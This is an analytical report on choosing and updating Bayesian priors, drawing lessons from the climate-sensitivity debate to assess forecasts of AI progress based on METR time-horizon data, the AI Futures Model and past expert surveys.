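Dave Frame, Myles Allen and colleagues proposed in 2005 that researchers use a flat prior on whichever quantity they were estimating. Annan and Hargreaves replied with an example in which someone measures X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. A flat prior on X gives a 2.3% chance that X is above 3, while a flat prior on X⁴ gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ is above 81, which is the same event. A person who believed both numbers would pay 97p for a bet that returns £1 if X is below 3, and 7p for a bet that returns £1 if X⁴ is above 81. Together the bets cost £1.04 and always return £1. A forecaster who used a flat prior on doubling times to estimate a doubling time, and then a flat prior on growth rates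 to estimate a growth rate, would be making the same mistake.

Annan reports in *ipcc ar4 comments* (2007) that Allen and Frame dismissed the point about high prior belief as "just a rhetorical flourish". But the IPCC accepted in its 2007 report that flat priors generally assign more belief to high climate sensitivities than priors based on expert judgement do. Nicholas Lewis, an independent climate researcher who disagrees with Annan about much else, also concluded in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014) that the flat prior made no sense.

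### An expert prior and the data behind it

To replace the flat prior, Annan and Hargreaves looked at what scientists had thought before the modern data. Svante Arrhenius estimated about 5°C in 1896, and the later model-based estimates that led up to Charney's range were all lower. For a full distribution, they used a composite that other researchers had built from a 1995 survey of climate experts.

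An earlier team had already updated that composite on the temperature record of the 20th century. Annan and Hargreaves acknowledged the objection that experts in 1995 knew how much the world had warmed and had probably allowed for it. They therefore instead used data from a satellite experiment that measured the radiation entering and leaving the Earth. The analysis of those data, published more than ten years after the survey, compared radiation with recent surface temperatures and did not use climate models or the long-term warming trend.

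The publication date is the weaker part of this argument. Annan and Hargreaves say that the raw measurements all came after Charney's report, but not that they all came after the 1995 survey, so some of the experts surveyed may have seen early readings. The content of the data is better evidence of independence, because the analysis didn't use the warming trend, which was the fact the experts knew best. Still, this argument is about what the experts could have relied on, and nobody asked them. AI forecasters would find it hard to make the same argument, since time horizons and benchmark scores mostly describe models that the experts have used.

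With the expert prior, the 90% interval for the sensitivity was 1.2 to 3.6°C. Annan and Hargreaves then tried a prior with deliberately exaggerated tails, proportional to

1 / ((S − 2.5)² + 3)

between 0 and 20°C. It gave a 15% chance of more than 6°C and a 5% chance of more than 10°C, but the interval widened only to 1.3 to 4.2°C. They also checked that this prior could not simply override the data. If the satellite had instead pointed clearly to a sensitivity of about 9°C, the interval would have been 6.4 to 14.3°C. The version of the paper that appeared in a journal in 2011 put the 95% limit close to 4°C.

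A long-tailed prior can make an average infinite. Annan (2009), in *uniform prior dead at last*, called his own long-tailed prior "fairly pathological and hard to recommend". If economic damage rises steeply enough with temperature, the expected loss under this prior is infinite, even for a tiny amount of extra carbon dioxide. Forecasts of AI growth have the same problem with much milder priors. If the logarithm of the doubling time is normally distributed, very short doubling times are improbable, but growth at those values is so fast that the average growth over five years is infinite. The median is finite and hardly depends on the tail, so a forecaster should report medians and intervals.

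### Whether probabilities can express ignorance

In *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), the climate scientist Judith Curry argued that scientists knew too little about the climate to justify any probability distribution for its sensitivity. In her view, climate models share large errors, so the spread of their results need not resemble the probabilities of how the real climate will behave. She warned that a precise curve could give economists false comfort and lead them to overlook extreme outcomes. She also quoted Annan and Hargreaves's own admission that no prior represents complete ignorance.

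Curry suggested methods that don't require a single probability for each event. In Dempster-Shafer theory, for example, an analyst can assign weight to a whole range without dividing it among the values inside. Each statement then has a lower bound on its probability, called belief, and an upper bound, called plausibility. A forecaster who knows only that the doubling time is between 2 and 20 months would give the statement "it exceeds 8 months" a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 100%.

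That accurately describes what a bare range implies, and none of the three priors at the start of this section shows it. But it doesn't help anyone who has to make a decision, and experts usually know more than a range. Annan and Hargreaves pointed out that economists were already using probability distributions for climate sensitivity, so the practical question was whether those distributions were reasonable. In the comments on *Yet more on uniform priors and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2013), Annan advised trying several priors to see how much the result changes. This addresses much of Curry's concern. If the answer varies from 17% to 67%, as it does for the doubling time, the forecaster should publish that range rather than a single number.

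### Lewis's case for objective priors

In *Pitfalls in climate sensitivity estimation*, Lewis (2015) argues that both flat priors and expert priors are wrong for climate data. When the data are weak, flat priors fatten the upper tail, and an expert prior mostly returns the experts' opinion. He prefers to calculate the prior from how the measurement works. Such priors, of which the Jeffreys prior is the best known, give more weight to values about which the data are more informative. Lewis judges a prior by whether the resulting 90% intervals, for example, contain the true value about 90% of the time.

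For a sensitivity S calculated from λ, this approach gives a prior proportional to 1/S², equivalent to a flat prior on λ. Lewis showed how much the choice could matter for a related quantity, the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year. He used the IPCC's estimates of how strongly human activity had heated the planet. Replacing the calculated prior with a flat one doubled the median with the 2007 estimates. It more than quadrupled the upper end of the central two-thirds interval with both the 2007 and 2013 estimates.

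The method would also give a clear answer for AI. A doubling time comes from the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the time horizons, and that slope is a growth rate. If the error in the slope doesn't depend on how steep the line is, the method produces a prior that is flat in growth rates. Over a range of 2 to 20 months, this prior has a median of 3.6 months and gives only a 17% chance of a doubling time above 8 months.

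Few forecasters would have believed that before seeing data, but Lewis doesn't ask them to, because he regards such a prior as a weighting function with no probabilistic meaning. In the 2013 comments, Annan asked him whether a flat prior from 0 to 20°C assigns a 70% probability to values above 6°C. Lewis agreed that it does if it is read as a probability distribution, but he didn't agree that a prior must be read that way. Annan replied that "prior" is short for "prior probability distribution".

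The statistician Andrew Gelman sided with Annan. In *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), he wrote that a prior is a model of the world that encodes information, and that there is no general reason to think the Jeffreys prior is a good one in any particular case. He added that the likelihood also rests on assumptions and deserves no special status. In *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (2020), Annan and Hargreaves object that the Jeffreys prior gives zero probability to possibilities that the data can't detect, which they call "see no evil".

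They also show what can happen when someone interprets a weak measurement without using prior knowledge. A man drops a stone from head height, and a colleague with a stopwatch accurate to about a quarter of a second measures a fall of 0.6 seconds. Read directly as a probability distribution, the measurement implies a 16% chance that the man is less than 60 cm tall. Combined with common knowledge of men's heights, it adds almost nothing. The result ought to resemble the prior in this case, though Lewis complains about that same resemblance when researchers use expert opinion.

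His complaint is fair when the experts are overconfident, and his intervals are a useful check on a result that relies heavily on expert estimates. But pre-data estimates are meant to add expert knowledge to a forecast, and a prior designed to contain as little information as possible can't do that. It is least suitable for questions such as whether the growth rate will change, where the data provide little evidence and the forecaster needs whatever the experts know.

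### Combining the priors of several experts

In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues, including Annan and Hargreaves, combined evidence from the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past. They did not start from expert opinion because, they wrote, expert judgements and climate models don't fully represent what is known and aren't fully independent of the other evidence, particularly the temperature record. Their main calculation used a flat prior on λ.

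The resulting two-thirds interval was 2.6 to 3.9°C, and the 90% interval was 2.3 to 4.7°C. When they changed the prior and other assumptions, the two-thirds interval stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C. They estimated the sensitivity from the first 150 years after a rise in carbon dioxide, which gives a slightly different value from the final equilibrium. By this standard, Annan and Hargreaves were right that the very high values came mostly from the flat priors, but their limit near 4°C was somewhat too low, and their expert-based interval of 1.2 to 3.6°C was low at both ends.

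Two members of the team have since suggested a way to bring the experts back in. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, recommend that the organisers of an assessment first fix a model and its parameters. Each expert then states a prior for every parameter, and all experts begin with equal weight. The data change the weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × ∫ p(y | θ) pᵢ(θ) dθ

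where pᵢ(θ) is the prior of expert i. The integral is the probability that this expert's prior gave to the data that actually arrived. The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' individual posteriors. A forecaster who averages the experts' probabilities and then applies Bayes' rule gets exactly the same result, so the method is less of a departure than it looks.

Marvel and Webb designed their weighting method to handle very confident experts. In their example, one expert's prior is so narrow around an extreme value that the evidence barely moves it. An ordinary average of the posteriors would still give that expert half the total weight, but their method gives the expert almost none.

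An invented AI example shows the same effect, using the data from the start of this report (5 months, with a log standard deviation of 0.20).

| Expert | Prior median and 90% interval (months) | Weight before the data | Weight after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 10 (4 to 25) | 33% | 17% |
| Confident of slow growth | 10 (8.5 to 11.8) | 33% | 1% |
| Confident of fast growth | 5.5 (4.7 to 6.5) | 33% | 82% |

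The first two experts have the same median, but the one with the narrow interval loses nearly all influence. The third expert was just as confident but gains the most influence, because the data matched that expert's estimate.

This makes the method risky for AI surveys. If the third expert had seen METR's results before answering, the close match would show no skill, but that expert would still get more weight than someone who had reasoned well without seeing them. In ordinary pooling, double counting makes the forecast a little too narrow, but here it also distorts how much weight each expert gets. A forecaster should use these weights only with estimates that clearly predate the data.

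Reading an old survey this way also requires people to trust it. A reader of Annan's blog suggested formally recording expert opinion so that scientists could use it as a prior ten years later. The reply was that those scientists would "decide they know much better" and discard it. The 2020 team did leave out expert priors, but it gave better reasons for doing so.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

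In both fields, researchers measure one quantity but are interested in its reciprocal, so a flat prior can badly distort their estimates. Experts in both fields also know the main data, and each field has a widely quoted range that at first had no stated probability.

Climate scientists face a similar question about whether a trend will last. Evidence from the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, shows how the climate responded when it was much colder, but the response may differ in a warmer world. Marvel and Webb add a parameter for this difference. With flat priors on both the feedback and the difference, the ice-age data barely constrain either, and much of the probability goes to values that most scientists would consider absurd. An informed prior on the difference narrows the resulting range considerably. A flat prior on a parameter for accelerating AI progress could distort a forecast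 in the same way.

The choice of data can matter as much as the prior. Marvel and Webb apply the same model and flat prior on λ to different estimates of how cold the ice age was and what caused the cooling. One estimate gives a 90% interval for climate sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.7°C, and another gives 2.6 to 4.7°C.

The comparison fails because climate sensitivity is a roughly fixed property of the Earth, while the doubling time of AI time horizons can change. Satellite readings, thermometers and ice-age sediments all provide evidence about nearly the same number, so the evidence accumulates, and an estimate from 1979 is still an estimate of what scientists want to know today. The doubling time depends on how much companies spend, which chips governments let them buy, and how much research AI systems do themselves. An expert's estimate from 2022 may therefore have been right at the time but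 be a poor guide to the doubling time in 2028.

Climate scientists keep human choices out of their definition of climate sensitivity, which is the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. They then calculate warming separately for each scenario of future emissions. AI forecasters can similarly put one prior on the progress that a tenfold increase in computing power brings and another on how fast computing power will grow. A new law or a fall in investment would then change the second prior and leave most of the first intact. The separation is less clean than in climate science because better algorithms also depend on how many people and machines are used to search for them.

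## Updating the prior on capability data

The doubling time of AI time horizons can change, so a forecaster who learns from past measurements needs an assumption about how the past relates to the future. The likelihood should include that assumption and an estimate of how wrong each measurement could be. To predict when an event will happen, such as AI taking over all the coding at an AI company, the forecaster also has to decide which time horizon the event corresponds to.

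METR's data determine the recent growth rate fairly well. They contain little information about whether that rate will last, and almost none about the horizon a milestone requires, so the posterior stays close to the prior on both questions.

### How wrong a measured horizon can be

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR fits a separate curve to each AI system by choosing the horizon and slope that maximise

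Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over tasks. S is the share of the system's attempts at a task that succeeded, usually out of eight, and p is the success probability that the curve gives for a task of that length. The weight w is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so that twenty similar tasks count for less than twenty unrelated ones.

Until March 2026, METR's calculation also contained a penalty for steep slopes, which METR later described as a mistake. The penalty is mathematically equivalent to a normal prior centred on a slope of zero, which would mean that AI systems do equally well on short and long tasks. Removing it lowered the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The estimates for older systems changed less, because METR had plenty of tasks both easier and harder than their horizons.

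Other choices matter even more for the strongest systems. The table shows how they change the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon when METR ran these checks.

| Analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 hours |
| Pretending it passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Same slope for all AI systems | 8.4 hours |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
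| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |

In the second row, a better record gives a shorter horizon because the standard curve can only account for failures on very easy tasks by becoming shallow, and a shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The version with a common slope is the most credible alternative because it best predicted the results when METR withheld one family of tasks at a time. The noise correction is the least certain, since METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

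METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of error than any of these. Cotra reports that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent rate, so the measurement of one new system is very weak evidence that growth has sped up or slowed down.

ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best professionals, it has underestimated how long those tasks would take an ordinary professional, and the true horizons have grown faster than the measured ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

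### The recent doubling time

In the first version of METR's dataset, horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023, with an interval of 129 to 211 days. METR reports that the January 2026 revision shortened this to 131 days. Measured from 2019, the doubling time is about 196 days in both versions.

These estimates are precise enough to overwhelm most expert priors. If 129 to 211 days is a 95% interval, the log standard deviation is 0.13. If the newer estimate of 4.3 months has the same uncertainty, the invented experts from the beginning of this report, who expected 10 months, would update to 4.5. Experts who were just as unsure but expected 20 months would update to 4.7. The prior therefore matters little to a forecaster who only wants to know how fast horizons have been growing.

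The difference between 131 and 196 days reflects faster growth after 2023 than before. It is harder to tell whether the growth rate changed once or keeps rising.

### Four curves that fit the same data

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's version 1.1 data, which runs up to GPT-5.2, compared four models of how AI ability changes over time. The analyst treated the tasks like exam questions, estimating the ability of every AI system and the difficulty of every task together. How long a task takes humans predicts its difficulty only on average. In the simplest model, ability rises in a straight line, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially. Two others, a quadratic curve and a power law, let growth accelerate. In the fourth, ability levels off.

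The analyst compared the four curves using ELPD-LOO, a score that estimates how well a model would predict each result if that result were left out of the fitting. The score for each result is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that result, and the total is the sum over all results. The best and worst curves differed by about six points.

The six-point difference between the best and worst curves is small for a dataset as large as METR's. Six points in the logarithm means the best curve gave the full set of results about 400 times as much probability as the worst. But the dataset contains several thousand combinations of system and task, so the best curve gave a typical result only about 0.2% more probability. All four curves also had the same Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) of 0.067.

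The score is also a weak test of growth curves in particular, because the analyst allowed each system's ability to lie above or below the curve. When one result for GPT-5.2 is left out, its results on the other tasks still show how able it is, whatever the shape of the trend. A more demanding test would leave out all systems released after a certain date and predict their results from those of earlier systems.

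A METR researcher objected that some of the curves would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. When the analyst added the older systems, the scores differed by only about three points, though none of the smooth curves fit the change of pace in the middle of the series well.

The forecasts differ far more than the scores. AI eventually reaches a horizon of one month of human work under three of the curves, but almost never does under the fourth. A forecaster who gives each curve a 25% probability before seeing METR's data should still give each roughly 25% afterwards.

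Choosing the best-scoring curve and discarding the others would amount to giving that curve a prior of 100%. Steady exponential growth, a common default among forecasters, is no more neutral than the other curves. The forecaster should base each curve's probability on considerations outside the time-horizon data, such as how long companies can keep increasing their spending and how much AI will speed up AI research. Readers will disagree about these, so the forecaster should also publish each curve's forecast separately.

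New data will not quickly show whether doubling times are constant or shrinking. Suppose one curve doubles every four months, while the other takes four months for its first doubling and 10% less time for each doubling after that. After a year the horizons differ by a factor of 1.3, much less than the uncertainty about a single system's horizon. After two years they differ by a factor of 6.5, but by then the faster curve has gone through almost nine doublings and may have passed the milestone the forecaster wanted to predict.

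### Which horizon does a milestone require?

The AI Futures Model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. Its first version estimated the arrival date from the time horizon at an 80% success rate, so someone had to judge how long that horizon must be for an automated coder. The creators' later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that nobody knows the required length, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

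How much this number matters depends on whether growth accelerates. The table shows when the 80% horizon reaches one year, three years or 125 years of work; the Bayesian reanalysis also considered the 125-year threshold. The table starts from Opus 4.6's horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026 and a four-month doubling time, and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | One year of work | Three years | 125 years |
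|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | mid-2028 | mid-2028 | late 2028 |
| the same time | late 2029 | early 2030 | late 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | early 2032 | mid-2033 | late 2040 |

The model calculates growth from computing power and research effort, not calendar time, so these dates are not its own forecasts. But they show why critics have concentrated on its parameter for how difficult each further doubling is. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 years delays the date by seven months if doublings get easier, and by almost nine years if they get harder. For the highest threshold, changing the difficulty parameter alone moves the date by twelve years, and METR's data can't be used to determine which of the three rows is right.

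The phrase "80% success" is ambiguous because AI systems find some tasks much harder than others that take people equally long. In the Bayesian reanalysis, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty that took people 21 minutes. For a randomly chosen task, which might be unusually hard, the length was 0.8 minutes. METR's own figure was about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR also used the random-task definition but got task lengths about twice METR's for recent systems, so the statistical model matters as well as the definition.

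METR's tasks may also be easier for AI than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, horizons on real work would trail the benchmark by five doublings, or almost two years at the current rate. Naam found that the gap was widening, in which case the benchmark's growth rate would not apply to real work either.

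METR's November 2026 update gives some support to this concern. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task whose answers no program can check.

### The AI Futures Model in early 2026

The group behind the model published three sets of revisions in 2026, so readers can see how data and judgement each changed a forecast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to METR's revised dataset and added three new systems. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's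 moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The new doubling times are judgements, but they follow the data closely. The old value of 5.5 months nearly matches the 165-day doubling time in METR's first dataset, and the new values lie on either side of the 131 days in the second. The two forecasters in effect replaced one measurement with a better one of mostly the same systems, which avoided counting the same evidence twice.

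The cut from three years to one has no such measurement behind it. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain it by how impressive Opus 4.6 was, which is reasonable evidence to use. If a system with a short horizon proves very useful to programmers, the horizon needed to replace them may be shorter than expected. But nobody wrote down how useful Opus 4.6 should have been if the requirement were one year or three, so we can't check whether the evidence justified a cut by a factor of three rather than, say, 1.5. Opus 4.6 also helped shorten the estimated doubling time. Its benchmark results and its usefulness at work are different observations, but they overlap, so some of the evidence may have been counted twice.

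Assuming steady growth from Opus 4.6's horizon, a rough calculation gives a wait of 68 months with the old values and 43 with Kokotajlo's new ones. The shorter doubling time accounts for about 18 months of the 25-month difference, and the lower requirement for about six.

### Coding speed-up and revenue

In August the group added two ways of dating the automated coder that do not need a time horizon. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The other, which the authors trust most, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

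T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, d is the doubling time and T is the wait. Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028.

This formula is simple enough to show how a forecaster can test a forecast by swapping priors. The forecaster changes one input to a value that an informed person might defend, holds the others fixed and sees how far the date moves. The alternative values below all come from *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

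| Input changed | Reason for the alternative | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | spring 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | Trend in the staff surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model | November 2027 |
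| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | Median in the full AI Futures Model | September 2028 |

The required uplift, which was the weak point of the time-horizon method, makes a difference of only four months, while the present uplift makes a difference of more than two and a half years. Researchers could measure the present uplift now, whereas nobody can measure the horizon that an automated coder will need. The new method's main uncertainty is therefore one that data can reduce, although the available data are mostly employees' guesses about their own productivity.

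A forecaster should also change inputs in pairs, because the effect of one can depend on the other, as with the required horizon and the difficulty of further doublings. If swapping a prior makes little difference, the forecaster can leave it alone and spend the time on the others, but if the difference is large, readers need to see the resulting range of dates.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he guessed the inputs for all three himself, and two of the methods convert capability into a date using the same growth assumptions as the third, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasters would be. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledged that a wish to confirm their existing views could have influenced them.

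Each author then weighted the methods and adjusted the result by judgement.

| Automated coder, August 2026 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown errors in the model, because a similar adjustment to its predecessor had turned out well. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, but he lowered this to 60% because the model seemed too confident. Lifland and Kokotajlo had seen the same data and used the same model, yet their 90% dates are forty years apart.

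### A result the model gave less than 4%

In November METR published an estimate that was very unlikely under the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information from the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

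*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80% of a doubling on a log scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November below 4%.

The group responded with a formal update. Its model produces thousands of simulated futures from randomly drawn inputs, and the group kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Discarding simulations that disagree with an observation applies Bayes' rule without writing out the formula. In the remaining futures, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" (AI that a company would choose over its whole human research staff) was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in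 May 2026, the median date became later, because progress had been accelerating less steeply in the futures that met both conditions.

They formed an overall judgement from this result and from direct extrapolations of several trends, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

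| Revision in 2026 | How the authors made it |
|---|---|
| Doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 | Judgement that closely followed METR's new estimate |
| Required horizon from three years to one | Fresh judgement |
| Adding uplift and revenue, and weighting the methods | New model structure, with weights set by judgement |
| Keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 | Formal update |
| Overall forecasts in November | Judgement, informed by the formal update and simpler extrapolations |

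Only one row is a formal update, and its filter used 1.7 as the true value even though METR's range was 1.3 to 3. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model's median speed-up for November was 1.2, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. Treating METR's range as a 90% interval gives it a log standard deviation of 0.25. Weighting the two estimates by their precision then gives a speed-up of about 1.4, whereas the filter would move the forecast to 1.7.

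If fewer than one simulation in 25 reaches the observed value, filtering also relies on the tail of the prior, which the people who set it had least reason to examine. The new forecast then depends on why those few simulations reached that value, and a slightly different tail could have produced a very different date.

### When the prior and the data conflict

The precision formula doesn't show whether the prior and the measurement conflict, so a forecaster has to check separately by calculating how probable the measurement was under the prior. This calculation should include the measurement's error. Under the model in the invented example, the true speed-up has only a 4% chance of reaching 1.7, but the *measured* speed-up has a 14% chance, because a noisy estimate will often be too high. A 14% chance makes the result mildly surprising but doesn't require rebuilding the model.

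If the measurement is still very improbable under the prior after this correction, the forecaster should look for the cause before combining the two. The data may be wrong. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's estimate and have reason to give it a wider error range than METR did.

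The data may also be right but have an explanation that the model leaves out. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic probably increased its computing power for experiments faster than before, since more productive researchers can make use of more experiments. Twice the usual amount would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any further help from AI. A filter on AI's contribution can't detect this, because it assumes METR's 80% share and selects only inputs that would produce it.

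Tadepalli also doubts the reports of individual productivity that made the acceleration look plausible. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The full speed-up from AI must be larger, as Tadepalli expects, because this comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. But that omission is not nearly enough to explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

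His other objection is that METR's report covers the automation of AI research at one company, not whether automated research would soon lead to AI that surpasses experts in every field. People with late forecasts mostly disagree about that second step, and the report gives them no reason to change their minds on it. So if a model has expert-surpassing AI arriving soon after automated research, its prior on that step enters the forecast unchanged.

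Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new forecasts went too far and put the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even. He also suspected that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months. If he is right, the data conflicted with the prior partly because people had not updated it when they should have. Someone who had taken those statements seriously from the start should have changed their forecast much less in November, because METR's report covers the same events.

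Sometimes the forecaster finds nothing wrong with the data or the model and has to conclude that the prior was too narrow. The expert in the previous section who was confident of slow growth gave a doubling time of 10 months, with an interval of 8.5 to 11.8. Under that prior, there was a 0.1% chance of data pointing to 5 months or less, given a log standard deviation of 0.20 for the data. Combining the prior with a measured value of 5 months using the precision formula still gives 8.7 months, with an interval of 7.5 to 10.1, which excludes the measured value.

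The forecaster can avoid this by allowing for the chance that the expert is overconfident. Suppose the forecaster gives the expert's narrow distribution 90% of the prior probability and gives the other 10% to a much wider one with the same median and a log standard deviation of 0.7. After the same data, the wide distribution has 73% of the probability and centres on 5.3 months, while the narrow one has 27% and still centres on 8.7. The forecast now has two peaks, reflecting a disagreement that one more measurement could resolve. The forecaster should set the 10% before seeing the data to avoid hindsight bias.

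## How accurate earlier estimates were, and how to adjust for it

In the last example, the forecaster allowed a 10% chance that the expert was overconfident. A better figure would come from how often similar experts have been wrong. Forecasters can now check about ten years of dated predictions about AI. Most of the recent ones underestimated progress, but one well-known scenario overestimated it, and the oldest survey was about right on the overall pace.

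### The same milestones in 2016 and 2022

In the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 narrow milestones, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker. In February 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, judged that AI had reached 10 of them, while the median answers implied about 9. If the milestones were independent, chance alone would usually put the count between 6 and 13. The result is consistent with the forecasts, but also with a modest bias in either direction.

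The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). None of the corrections Rethink Priorities tested would have improved it. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times as long gave a score of 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 gave 0.29. But 0.21 is not impressive, because giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that AI had reached, would have scored the same. The experts did have some idea of the order in which AI would reach the milestones, since shuffling their forecasts among the milestones raised the score to 0.31.

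These results depend on disputed judgments about which milestones AI had reached. After readers objected, the scorer decided that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain its moves in computer games. These changes worsened the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. Another disputed milestone was writing Python code for standard algorithms when "given only" a specification and examples. Language models had seen such code in training, but the scorer decided that this didn't count as being given it. The scorer's 90% range for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15.

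In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored the same list separately and found that the experts had predicted six milestones too late and six too early. Only one outcome fell outside their range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, but it had not. He counted a good high-school history essay as achieved in 2023, the year the experts had predicted, whereas Rethink Priorities had rejected it because teachers gave ChatGPT's essays poor marks.

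The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and its forecasts were far less accurate. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine milestones before the experts' median date and none after it. Eight of the nine came before the date by which the experts had given them a 10% chance of happening. Some had already happened when the survey opened, but ChatGPT achieved five others a few months after it closed, and the median forecasts had put those four to ten years away.

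Alexander suspects that experts decide how many years away a task is by how hard it sounds, whatever year they are asked. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved six years if experts had done only this, and not at all if experts had kept to their original dates. So the 2016 experts may have done well partly because language models happened to arrive about when their "five to ten years" ended. A forecaster who used the 2016 record to decide how to adjust the 2022 answers would have left them unchanged and been badly wrong.

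### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The superforecasters and experts in this tournament made their final forecasts in October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have outcomes so far. Four of those 38 were about AI performance. Three were about benchmarks that test competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and comprehension of long texts. The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

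| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

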